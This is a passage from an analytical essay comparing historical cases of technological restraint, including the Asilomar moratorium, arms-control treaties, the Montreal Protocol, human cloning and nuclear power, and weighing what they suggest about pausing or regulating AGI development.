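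Grace concluded that informal pressure among scientists can sometimes work well. She was much less sure that Asilomar would have prevented a disaster if the danger had been real. Suppose that organisms escape about once a month and that safety rules halve the rate. The rules would halve the problem if the organisms cause stomach aches, but would delay disaster by only about a month if the first escape destroys civilisation. The weakened bacteria were also tougher than people believed. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, later showed that they could live on nutrients from ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open.

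She also could not tell whether the scientists would have stopped for years if the evidence had looked worse. They wanted to continue, some thought restricting science was wrong in principle, and they tended to see other people's experiments as the dangerous ones. Pollack, who had raised the alarm, said he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. If he was right, AI researchers are poor judges of whether their own systems are safe enough.

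### Szilárd's secret

MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's companion study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb and tried to keep the relevant research out of print. Szilárd persuaded colleagues to withhold many sensitive results. The effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper on the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits. Several powers started nuclear weapons programmes after reading it. Grace thought Szilárd probably slowed the German project somewhat, though it fell far behind the American one for other reasons.

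Szilárd faced a harder task than Berg. One person could reveal a secret by publishing it, whereas a biologist who broke the moratorium in 1974 would not have stopped the others from observing it. Szilárd also had to work quietly among scientists in several countries on the eve of a world war, and he could not promise them a date when they could publish. Berg could argue his case in public, and the moratorium delayed his colleagues' research by only a few months.

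Berg and Szilárd both needed what Yudkowsky calls a unanimous strategy. In Berg's case, this was because a single laboratory might have made a dangerous germ. He got unanimity, or something very close to it, so such strategies can work. But he needed it only from a small profession, and it lasted seven months. Szilárd's failure is the better guide to what happens when one person can give the technology to everybody.

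### Brief, narrow and perhaps unnecessary

Critics of Asilomar disagree about whether it did too little or too much. The moratorium itself was brief, but strict rules stayed in place until January 1979, about four and a half years after the letter. That was a respectable delay for the experiments concerned, but it ended in safety rules rather than a permanent ban, so people who want AGI never to be built need a different precedent.

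The conference also left out weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The historian Charles Weiner said it dealt with "the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer had made a similar complaint in 1975, according to Inf'OGM (2025). Berg and Baltimore replied that the scientists had no control over germ warfare and no special right to settle ethical questions for everyone else. They also thought the narrow agenda made agreement possible. An attempt to copy the process for stem-cell research failed, in their view, because that dispute was about values rather than science.

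This defence is good on ethics but weaker on weapons. One of the conference's working groups did urge governments to ban military uses by treaty. In June 1982 the NIH committee decided that its guidelines need not mention weapons because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited them. The Soviet Union was then secretly breaking that convention, using recombinant DNA. A moratorium among scientists does not protect against a government that orders its own scientists to continue.

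A third complaint is that the people who wanted to do the research also decided how safe it was. Few public health experts took part. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH would be both funding and regulating the work. A later assessment, *Taking responsibility*, argues that such self-regulation won scientists autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust. The organisers did let in the press, and NIH held public hearings and later added non-biologists to its committee. Fredrickson also regretted the lack of outside experts, but his reason was that specialists in infection could have told the molecular biologists that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to start an epidemic. A broader group might therefore have written looser rules.

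The feared harm never appeared. Scientists have done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg said in 2004 that nobody had documented a hazard to public health from any of them. Watson came to regard the whole affair as a mistake. Berg agreed that they had overestimated the risk but thought it sensible to be careful when they had no data. He is right that a precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. At the time, most of the scientists he worked with thought there was probably little or no risk, but none would say zero. Finding out was worth a seven-month delay. But the lack of harm weakens the precedent, because nobody had to keep restraining themselves after the danger had proved real and the research had become profitable.

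### The anniversary meeting of 2025

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the first conference's fiftieth anniversary. Participants spent three months writing and endorsing separate appeals, which they called entreaties, rather than issuing a joint statement. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 had enough support to be published, which required the backing of only 10 per cent of participants. One condemned biological weapons, which the first conference had avoided discussing.

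Campaigners had challenged the 2025 meeting's legitimacy before it ended. In GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), they said that scientists must not be allowed to regulate themselves. Imperiale had come to a similar view, that researchers alone should not decide how science proceeds. He also said that cheap and widely available tools made it hard to imagine another meeting like the first. The organisers partly created their own difficulty in 2025 by inviting a much more varied group and giving it a much broader agenda. These changes answered the old criticisms but removed much of what had made agreement possible at the first meeting.

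### Borrowing the name for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre. According to CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre whose founders took part, the purpose was to discuss the challenges of AI and how to make it beneficial. The meeting produced 23 Asilomar AI Principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of those present. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that AI that improves itself should be under strict controls.

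Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium until they can meet to sort out the issues. The 2017 conference was held without a moratorium, and its principles did not call for stopping any experiments. AI researchers gave up very little by endorsing the principles, so the wide support for them is weak evidence that researchers would accept restraint.

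In March 2023, FLI made a request closer to that of the 1974 letter. Its open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

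The pause did not happen. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4, and in July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. The request was about as short as Berg's, so its length can't explain the different result. But it was less precise. Any molecular biologist could tell whether an experiment joined a tumour virus to a plasmid, while AI researchers had no agreed way to measure how powerful a system would be before training it. The letter also came mostly from people outside the companies that would have had to stop.

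AI companies have made more use of what followed the moratorium. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of "AI Safety Levels", under which more dangerous models require stronger safeguards. It modelled them loosely on biosafety levels, the laboratory standards that Asilomar helped to shape. Such a scheme can be useful, but only if somebody estimates the risk correctly and the containment works. In 1975, biologists could borrow air locks and safety cabinets from laboratories that already handled deadly germs.

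### Mirror life

Biologists have since made a more ambitious request. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial organism made from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that somebody might be able to build one in 10 to 30 years. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life themselves but gave it up. The group believes nobody is now trying to make a mirror bacterium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

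The warning came at least a decade before anyone could carry out the experiment, so it is an example of the early action that Grace could not find at Asilomar. It is also a call for scientists not to create the organism at all. ECOticias reports that two American funders have said they will not pay for such work. The Carnegie Endowment has proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a first step towards government action, which is roughly the order in which restraint developed after 1974.

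It is too early to call the promise not to build mirror bacteria a success, because it is easy to keep while nobody can build them. The United Nations' scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that the ability was growing, and that further progress could widen the range of people able to try, according to BBC Science Focus. Researchers also give up little by keeping the promise, since they can still make individual mirror molecules, which might be useful as drugs, and hardly anyone needs a living mirror bacterium. A moratorium on AGI, by contrast, would forbid what the companies pursuing it want to build.

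### Which conditions of 1975 hold for AI companies?

Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, so a moratorium might be easier to arrange than it was in 1974. But a finished model can spread more easily than a laboratory skill. Rice University gives the example of Evo 2, an AI model of genetic sequences whose makers left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Within a month of its publication, a user had put the virus data back and posted the altered model online. A moratorium among a few companies would therefore have to cover the release of models as well as their training.

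AI companies have no common funder like NIH. They raise money from competing investors and earn it from customers, and a company that paused could lose both to a rival. The closest equivalent may be their shared dependence on a few makers of advanced chips. Governments could use that dependence to enforce a rule, but a scientific committee could not.

Companies would also have more to gain from breaking an AI moratorium. A biologist in 1974 gained nothing from a forbidden experiment without publishing it, but a company could train a forbidden model in secret and use it to write software or improve its next model. A lack of announced violations would therefore be much weaker evidence that nobody had broken the moratorium.

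Some leaders of the field are now asking for restraint, which the biggest companies were not doing in March 2023. In 2026 Amodei, who heads one of those companies, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Berg, however, had already stopped his own experiment when he asked others to stop theirs, and rivals have more reason to suspect a chief executive who makes such a request while still competing. Fear of regulation and lawsuits could push AI companies towards self-restraint, as it pushed the biologists, provided the companies believe governments will act.

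The biologists could also expect their estimates of the risk to improve. They tested millions of altered bacteria under strict rules, saw no harm, and relaxed the rules for more bacteria of the same kind. AI developers can gather similar evidence about their current models, but a long safe record with weaker systems is poor evidence that a much stronger one is safe.

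## Which treaty bans have held, and which broke?

Biologists kept the Asilomar moratorium by agreement among themselves, but states that want to restrain each other usually write a treaty. Four non-nuclear treaties had very different results. The bans on blinding lasers and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer have held well. The ban on chemical weapons has held in most countries, but Syria broke it repeatedly. Governments valued battleships most, and the limits on them collapsed after fourteen years.

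| Treaty | Dates | Value of what it limited | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Signed 1922, lapsed at the end of 1936 | Very high, since battleships were the measure of naval power | Nobody formally, though governments watched each other's shipyards | Numbers held and weights crept up until Japan left |
| Montreal Protocol | Signed 1987, in force 1989 | High for industry, none for armies | Members' own reports, and scientists who measure the air | Members have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals |
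| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993, in force 1997 | Moderate, but high against people without masks | International inspectors | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria hid some and used gas |
| Protocol on blinding lasers | Adopted 1995, in force 1998 | Modest | Nobody | No army is known to have fielded one |

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas but not its possession. Talks on a treaty banning possession began in 1980 and took more than twelve years, by the dates in the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*. The resulting Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined.

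Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention declares its chemical weapons and destroys them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. It also declares civilian plants that handle certain listed chemicals. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that routine inspectors check the accuracy of these declarations and do not act as investigators. According to the American Chemical Society, they made more than 5,500 inspections between 1997 and mid-2014 and reached about 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 declared industrial sites. Members may sell the most dangerous listed chemicals only to each other, so a country that stays out loses suppliers and customers.

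The treaty has a stronger tool for suspected cheating, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory at very short notice, and the accused country may not refuse. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

The destruction of declared chemical weapons was slow but complete. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* reports that Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. Both missed the original deadline of 2007, Russia by ten years and the United States by sixteen. In July 2023, the OPCW confirmed that the last of the 72,304 declared tonnes had been destroyed (OPCW, 2023). The delays did the treaty little harm, probably because inspectors could see that the work was continuing.

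Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert American air strikes, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by the American estimate. Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 sites. The OPCW, which oversees the treaty, believed there were about 100 more, according to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026). In 2017 the Syrian air force used sarin and chlorine against the village of Latamenah. Dual-use substances such as chlorine are hard to ban. Chlorine has so many industrial uses that it isn't on the treaty's lists, though using it as a weapon is still a violation.

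The United States fired missiles at Syria in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. The OPCW's members did not punish Syria until 2021, when they voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its voting rights (Asharq Al-Awsat). Russia and China voted against. In May 2026, after rebels had overthrown Assad, inspectors working with the new government found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (UN News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By September they had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed in front of inspectors since 2014 (L'Orient Today, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*).

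The inspectors in Syria did better than outsiders had done with Soviet germ weapons. From 2014 on they refused to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, so other governments knew that something was probably missing. But it took a revolution to find the weapons, and a twelve-year gap between suspicion and discovery would be too long for a treaty on AGI.

Syria may not be the only violator. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks, someone used the nerve agent Novichok to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In 2023, Russia, Iran and Myanmar were suspected of keeping undeclared stocks, according to The Malaysian Insight's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023).

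### The protocol on blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies could have built a laser that blinds soldiers permanently, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale. That October, states adopted a protocol that bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It also bans members from transferring such weapons to anyone, but not from developing or owning them, and it has no inspectors.

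CNAS counts the ban on blinding lasers among the most successful, and found in 2022 that no military had fielded them, although many could. The success is odd because armies are still allowed to kill the soldiers they may not blind. CNAS attributes it to the ban's narrow scope. Armies may still use lasers to find targets or to dazzle an enemy temporarily, which has much the same effect on the battlefield as blinding.

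The protocol shows that states can act before a weapon spreads, as a treaty on AGI would have to, but it is weaker evidence of what they would give up.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and states signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

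The first version of the Montreal Protocol was fairly weak, requiring industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members then tightened it twice, and industrial countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

When states signed the Montreal Protocol, industry had no substitutes ready for many uses of CFCs, although people often credit the treaty's success to their existence. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980 because they would cost more than CFCs and nobody would buy them without regulation. In 1986 it said it could have some in about five years if regulation created a market. American producers began to support international limits that year, partly because they feared a national law that would bind them but not their foreign competitors. DuPont earned only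 about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs, and it could hope to sell the replacements.

The Montreal Protocol used trade rules to discourage countries from staying out and taking over the CFC business. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, or later sell to them, and they restricted imports from non-members of goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. From 1990 a fund also paid developing countries' extra costs of complying, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty.

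The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors. Members report what they make and trade, and scientists can check those reports by measuring gases in the air. In 2018, scientists announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell within a couple of years. Training an AI system leaves no similar trace in the atmosphere, although a large data centre's heavy power use could help reveal it.

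Countries were also less tempted to cheat than they would be in an arms race. American officials estimated that the benefits of cutting CFCs, mostly fewer skin cancers, would be many times the cost even if the United States acted alone. A country that gave up AGI alone would gain little safety, because an AGI built elsewhere could still destroy it.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were starting a battleship race that none of them could comfortably afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap thirty American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction. The conference produced a treaty in February 1922.

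The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The five powers also agreed to build almost no battleships for ten years, and later extended the halt to the end of 1936. The treaty set separate, smaller limits for aircraft carriers.

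The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not provide for verification. CNAS suggests that governments expected to spot violations themselves, since a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that is hard to hide. Governments could count each other's ships but not weigh them, so they evaded the treaty mainly on weight and design. Italy built cruisers well over the limit and reported them as legal. British designers put water into the protective compartments of two battleships and left it out of the official weight. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so all five navies began building cruisers of the largest permitted size. Britain, the United States and Japan did not close that gap until 1930.

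Japan resented that the Washington Naval Treaty allowed it less battleship tonnage than Britain or the United States. It gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired two years later. Britain laid down two battleships on January 1, 1937, the first day it was free to do so. That November, Japan laid down the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Its designers had started work in 1934, while the limits were still in force.

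### Does a pause store up a sudden jump?

Some opponents of an AI pause cite this rearmament as a warning. They argue that progress continues in everything the pause does not cover and takes effect all at once when the pause ends, which people in the AI debate call an "overhang". In an online argument about AI pauses, one participant gave the American navy as the clearest historical case. By the figures used there, it grew almost sixfold, from 1.96 million tons in 1940 to 11.27 million in 1945.

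The same participant thought aircraft carriers were the better measure, because they had come to decide battles at sea. The United States began the war with seven large carriers and one small one, and built 27 large and 114 small ones during it. If a small carrier counts as three-tenths of a large one, the country built the equivalent of 61.2 large carriers in about four years, more than eight times the 7.3 it had before the war.

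A researcher who had found overhangs uncommon in other technologies then checked the naval data. The tonnage figures seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. The figures were also unreliable, since they mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places they seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. A naval historian in the discussion made the more basic objection that the United States built all those carriers because it was at war. With neither the treaty nor the war, it would not have had thirty large carriers in 1945.

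The Washington Naval Treaty lapsed in 1936, but the great expansion of the US Navy began with a law of July 1940, passed after Germany had conquered France. The treaty had not been the only restraint, since until 1934 Congress had not even authorised a navy as large as the naval treaties allowed. A long halt in building can also destroy the capacity to resume. When Britain rearmed, it could make so little armour plate that it ordered some from Czechoslovakia.

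The overhang argument is partly right, because whatever a treaty leaves unlimited can keep improving during a pause. No treaty limited naval aircraft between the wars, so they improved enormously, and every new carrier benefited. Suppose an AI treaty stopped large training runs for two years but let chipmakers keep doubling the world's compute every year. The first run after the pause could use four times as much compute as the last one before it. AI would be no further ahead than it would have been without a pause, as the participant who raised the naval example accepted. But developers would skip the intermediate systems and lose any warning those systems might have given. Limiting chips as well would make this jump in compute smaller, and lifting the limits in stages would make it more gradual.

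### What makes a ban succeed?

In their CNAS study, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth look first at a weapon's military value and then at whether a limit on it is practical. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, yet states have kept them because they are so much more useful.

Whether a limit holds depends partly on how simple it is. In the Second World War, the main powers held large stocks of gas but hardly used it in battle. "No gas" was a rule that nobody could break by accident. Both sides had also wanted to spare cities, but the rule on bombing allowed attacks on military targets and forbade attacks on civilians, and bombers often could not tell where they were. On August 24, 1940, German crews who had lost their way bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, restraint soon ended, and the two sides went on to destroy each other's cities.

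For a rule to hold, states must also be able to obey it. International law required submarines to warn merchant ships and look after their crews, but a submarine that surfaced to do this was an easy target and had no room to take the crews aboard. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make very little difference to whether it holds.

Fear of retaliation matters much more. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This deterrent may not work for AGI. A country can answer gas with gas, but if the danger is loss of control, a country that built a second AGI in reply would endanger itself.

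Scharre and Lamberth also advise governments to define bans on new weapons by their purpose, because technical definitions go out of date. In 1899 states banned shells that spread poison gas. In April 1915 Germany instead released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters at Ypres and argued that this was legal. The advice suits lasers better than AGI, which could be dangerous whatever its purpose. A treaty on AGI would need a way to revise its technical limits.

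Their account is sensible, but it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, so it works better as a list of things to check than as a way to predict which bans will hold. They judge that gas had little value in 1939 partly because nobody used it, though the generals of 1915 had thought otherwise. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention among the most successful bans, despite the huge Soviet bioweapons programme.

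### How 33 treaties arranged their checking

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examine verification in more detail, comparing 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They used a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala.

Treaties between two states nearly always let them inspect each other. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it. Inspectors from an international body are used in 4.9 per cent of the mechanisms in two-party treaties, compared with 47.4 per cent of those in treaties with more members. International inspectors suit larger treaties because many states cannot easily organise visits to each other. An accused government also finds it harder to dismiss a neutral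 inspector.

International inspectors use cameras, seals and sensors eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by a rival state. But all ten clauses that protect spying by satellite and similar means come from two-party treaties. Another seven clauses forbid hiding things from satellites. A worldwide AI treaty that protected this kind of monitoring would therefore be new.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that such a treaty should rely on continuous monitoring of compute, with unusual use automatically triggering an inspection. They want the trigger to be automatic because, in their view, states do not request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally, as Syria had in Russia. They also expect inspectors to be hard to hire, since nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

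The comparison is good evidence of what governments have been willing to accept in treaties, which is useful to anyone drafting one. It doesn't measure how well those provisions worked, so it can't show that neutral inspectors catch more cheats. Some of the numbers are also small. With only 99 mechanisms in all, 4.9 per cent of the two-party ones can be at most four.

### Do states ban only what they do not want?

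Lamberth and Scharre agree with much of this objection. They find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, but they think it is too simple to say that states never restrain useful ones.

The ban on blinding lasers does not answer the objection that states give up only weapons they can do without, because armies gave up very little. The ban on chemical weapons answers it only in part. The United States and Russia gave up 70,000 tonnes that they had paid for, but both had nuclear weapons and better conventional ones. Gas was most useful to a government fighting people who had no masks and could not retaliate with gas, and the government in that position kept it.

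The Montreal Protocol is better evidence that states can be willing to restrict a profitable industry. But its members gave up CFCs while keeping refrigeration. An AI treaty might offer something similar by allowing narrower systems that design drugs or write software. This could satisfy many companies, but probably not military leaders who fear a rival's AGI. The protocol didn't have to address such a fear, because having more CFCs gave no country power over another.

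The naval treaty is the most direct answer to the objection. Battleships were the most prized weapons of their day, and the great powers scrapped them, including some they were still building. They did so because a race would have been ruinously expensive and because cutting together kept their relative strength about the same. The treaty also set a ceiling above zero, so a cruiser that was 1,500 tons too heavy gave no decisive advantage. It lasted only while all five governments preferred the limits to a race, and after about twelve years Japan no longer did. The precedent should encourage someone who thinks researchers could solve alignment in that time, but it offers much less to someone who wants AGI never to be built.

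## Which useful technologies were held back without a treaty?

National laws, regulators, funders and public disapproval have held back several technologies that could have been worth billions of dollars a year. Scientists have almost entirely avoided cloning people and editing genes that children would inherit. Some countries rejected nuclear power and genetically modified crops while others adopted them, and solar geoengineering has hardly got beyond computer models. These cases are good evidence that people do not always build a useful technology when they can, but weaker evidence about AGI, because no government thought it needed any of these technologies to survive a rival.

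### Grace's list

In her December 2022 essay, Grace argued that the world "barely pursues any technologies", and that even valuable ones often advance much more slowly than they could because people worry about safety or ethics. Her examples included nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, recreational drugs, geoengineering and much medical research. She offered the list as a guess and did not investigate each item. Some of these technologies were held back only in certain countries. France banned fracking in 2011, for example, while the United States used it to become the world's largest producer of oil and gas.

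Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. About 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. The delay came from neglect rather than deliberate restraint, but it counts against the idea that demand produces every useful invention as soon as it is possible.

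Her most strongly held view, and the point of her parody of her colleagues, was that people should judge ambitious political plans by the same standard as ambitious technical ones. She thought it far from obvious that slowing AI would be harder than designing a safe version of a machine that could take over the world, and doing so before anybody built a dangerous one. Her criticism of this double standard is fair, but it doesn't show that coordination would succeed, and someone who thinks both tasks are nearly hopeless can agree with it.

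### The AI Impacts case studies

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, later studied some of these examples in detail. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. For each case, the researchers estimate how much value people gave up and ask why.

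*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, from AI Impacts, lists estimates from three case studies that Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, finished in 2023. He estimated that solar geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and that countries that resist nuclear power give up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The third study covers human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. Heninger estimated that not using these trials against COVID-19 lost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

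His colleague Korzekwa (2023) compared the cases in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* and found that social norms were powerful, especially when they backed up enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators might have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps its whole business. Regulators also had an incentive to refuse, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something good. Keeping a technology out of use slowed its development, since engineers learn to make things cheaper and safer by making more of them.

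Korzekwa's biggest doubt was about who would have benefited. An earlier vaccine would have been very valuable to the world but much less so to Pfizer, so the company may not have been very tempted. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create. The project also sought out cases where restraint succeeded, so it can suggest why restraint works but not how often.

The table covers the examples that people most often raise for AI, with cloning and gene editing shown separately.

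| Technology | What people gave up | What held it back | Everywhere? | For good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning people | Children with one person's genes | Law, stigma, danger and low demand | Yes, as far as anyone knows | So far |
| Inheritable gene editing | Possible protection from disease | Law, stigma and lack of funding | Nearly, with three known children | Uncertain, since companies are now interested |
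| Nuclear power | Reliable electricity with little air pollution | Regulation, cost and public votes | No | No, several countries have changed their minds |
| Modified crops | Easier pest and weed control, and some better foods | European law, and shoppers' distrust | No | Partly, since Europe is loosening its rules |
| Solar geoengineering | A cheap way to cool the planet | Scientists' disapproval, funders and campaigners | Nearly, apart from tiny releases | Uncertain, since research money is growing |

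### Human cloning and gene editing

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Some technologists assumed that people would be next. Between 1997 and 2002, the magazine *WIRED* routinely presented human cloning as the future, as Karpf recounts in *The myth of technological inevitability*. One *WIRED* contributor, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called fear of clones a form of racism.

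Most countries with a policy on human cloning banned it. A European treaty also forbids both human cloning and inheritable gene editing, but Britain, Germany, China and the United States have not joined. The US House of Representatives voted for a cloning ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never passed one, so the country still has no federal law against cloning. A sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but offered no proof.

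Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks the restriction on human cloning succeeded simply because very few people want to clone themselves. The danger of the procedure must have helped too, since Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts. Companies now clone dogs, cats and polo ponies for paying customers, so the technique advanced where people objected less and failures mattered less.

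Germline editing makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and on December 30, 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. He had been released by April 2022. China's rules against the work carried few penalties at the time, but the country later made implanting edited or cloned human embryos a specific crime.

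By 2020, about 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none explicitly allowed it. Grace points out that countries reached this position without an explicit agreement, although editing might have made them more competitive. But a government that improved its people's genes would wait at least twenty years for any advantage, whereas AI developers earn money within months. The bans have also held back medical progress only a little so far, because most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can avoid it by screening embryos.

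The restraint may not last. In 2025 an American company called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether doctors could edit embryos safely. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications for trials of embryo editing, but a company could look for a country with looser rules.

### Nuclear power

France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy has had no working reactors since 1990. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger's study of nuclear power for AI Impacts, uses such contrasts to argue that political decisions determined who used the technology.

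The United States never banned nuclear power, but reactors begun there in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger blames increasingly strict safety rules, some of which changed while reactors were under construction, though he could not tell whether opponents of nuclear power intended to slow construction and raise costs. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is a less likely cause, because costs had been climbing since about 1970. After the accident, however, the United States did not commit to a new reactor for nearly three decades, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age*.

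Regulation was probably only part of the problem. The Carnegie Endowment's *New Nuclear* also points to waste, safety concerns and a long record of overruns. In 2017 two South Carolina utilities abandoned a pair of half-built reactors after spending about $9 billion, although they had their licences.

To estimate what Americans lost, Heninger imagined moving a fifth of the country's electricity, 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear. This would prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution and, if nuclear power were $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour, save $16 billion a year. The financial saving depends on American builders cutting their costs to roughly South Korea's level. Coal's share has also fallen a long way since 2010, and replacing natural gas instead would save hardly any money and about 2,000 lives.

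Voters and politicians made the decision more directly in Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Germany, which got about a fifth of its electricity from reactors in 2010, decided after Fukushima to close them all and shut the last three in April 2023. A study that Heninger cites found that closing the first half of the reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, while Japan has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima.

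Meanwhile, China and India kept building reactors. But Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that American rules slowed the technology everywhere, because even the newest plants use reactor types developed before 1970. Some governments have since changed their minds. In 2025, Belgium repealed its plan to abandon nuclear power. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for its data centres from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which the owner plans to restart.

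### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, and farmers worldwide now grow them on about 200 million hectares. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. It currently allows farmers to grow only one, an insect-resistant maize grown mostly in Spain. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban even approved crops in their territory, and more than half have done so.

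Europeans gave up less than this suggests, because they still import large amounts of genetically modified soya to feed their animals. Their distrust also affected farmers elsewhere. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat, partly because growers feared that foreign customers would refuse it. A large market can therefore discourage a technology abroad if producers need to sell there.

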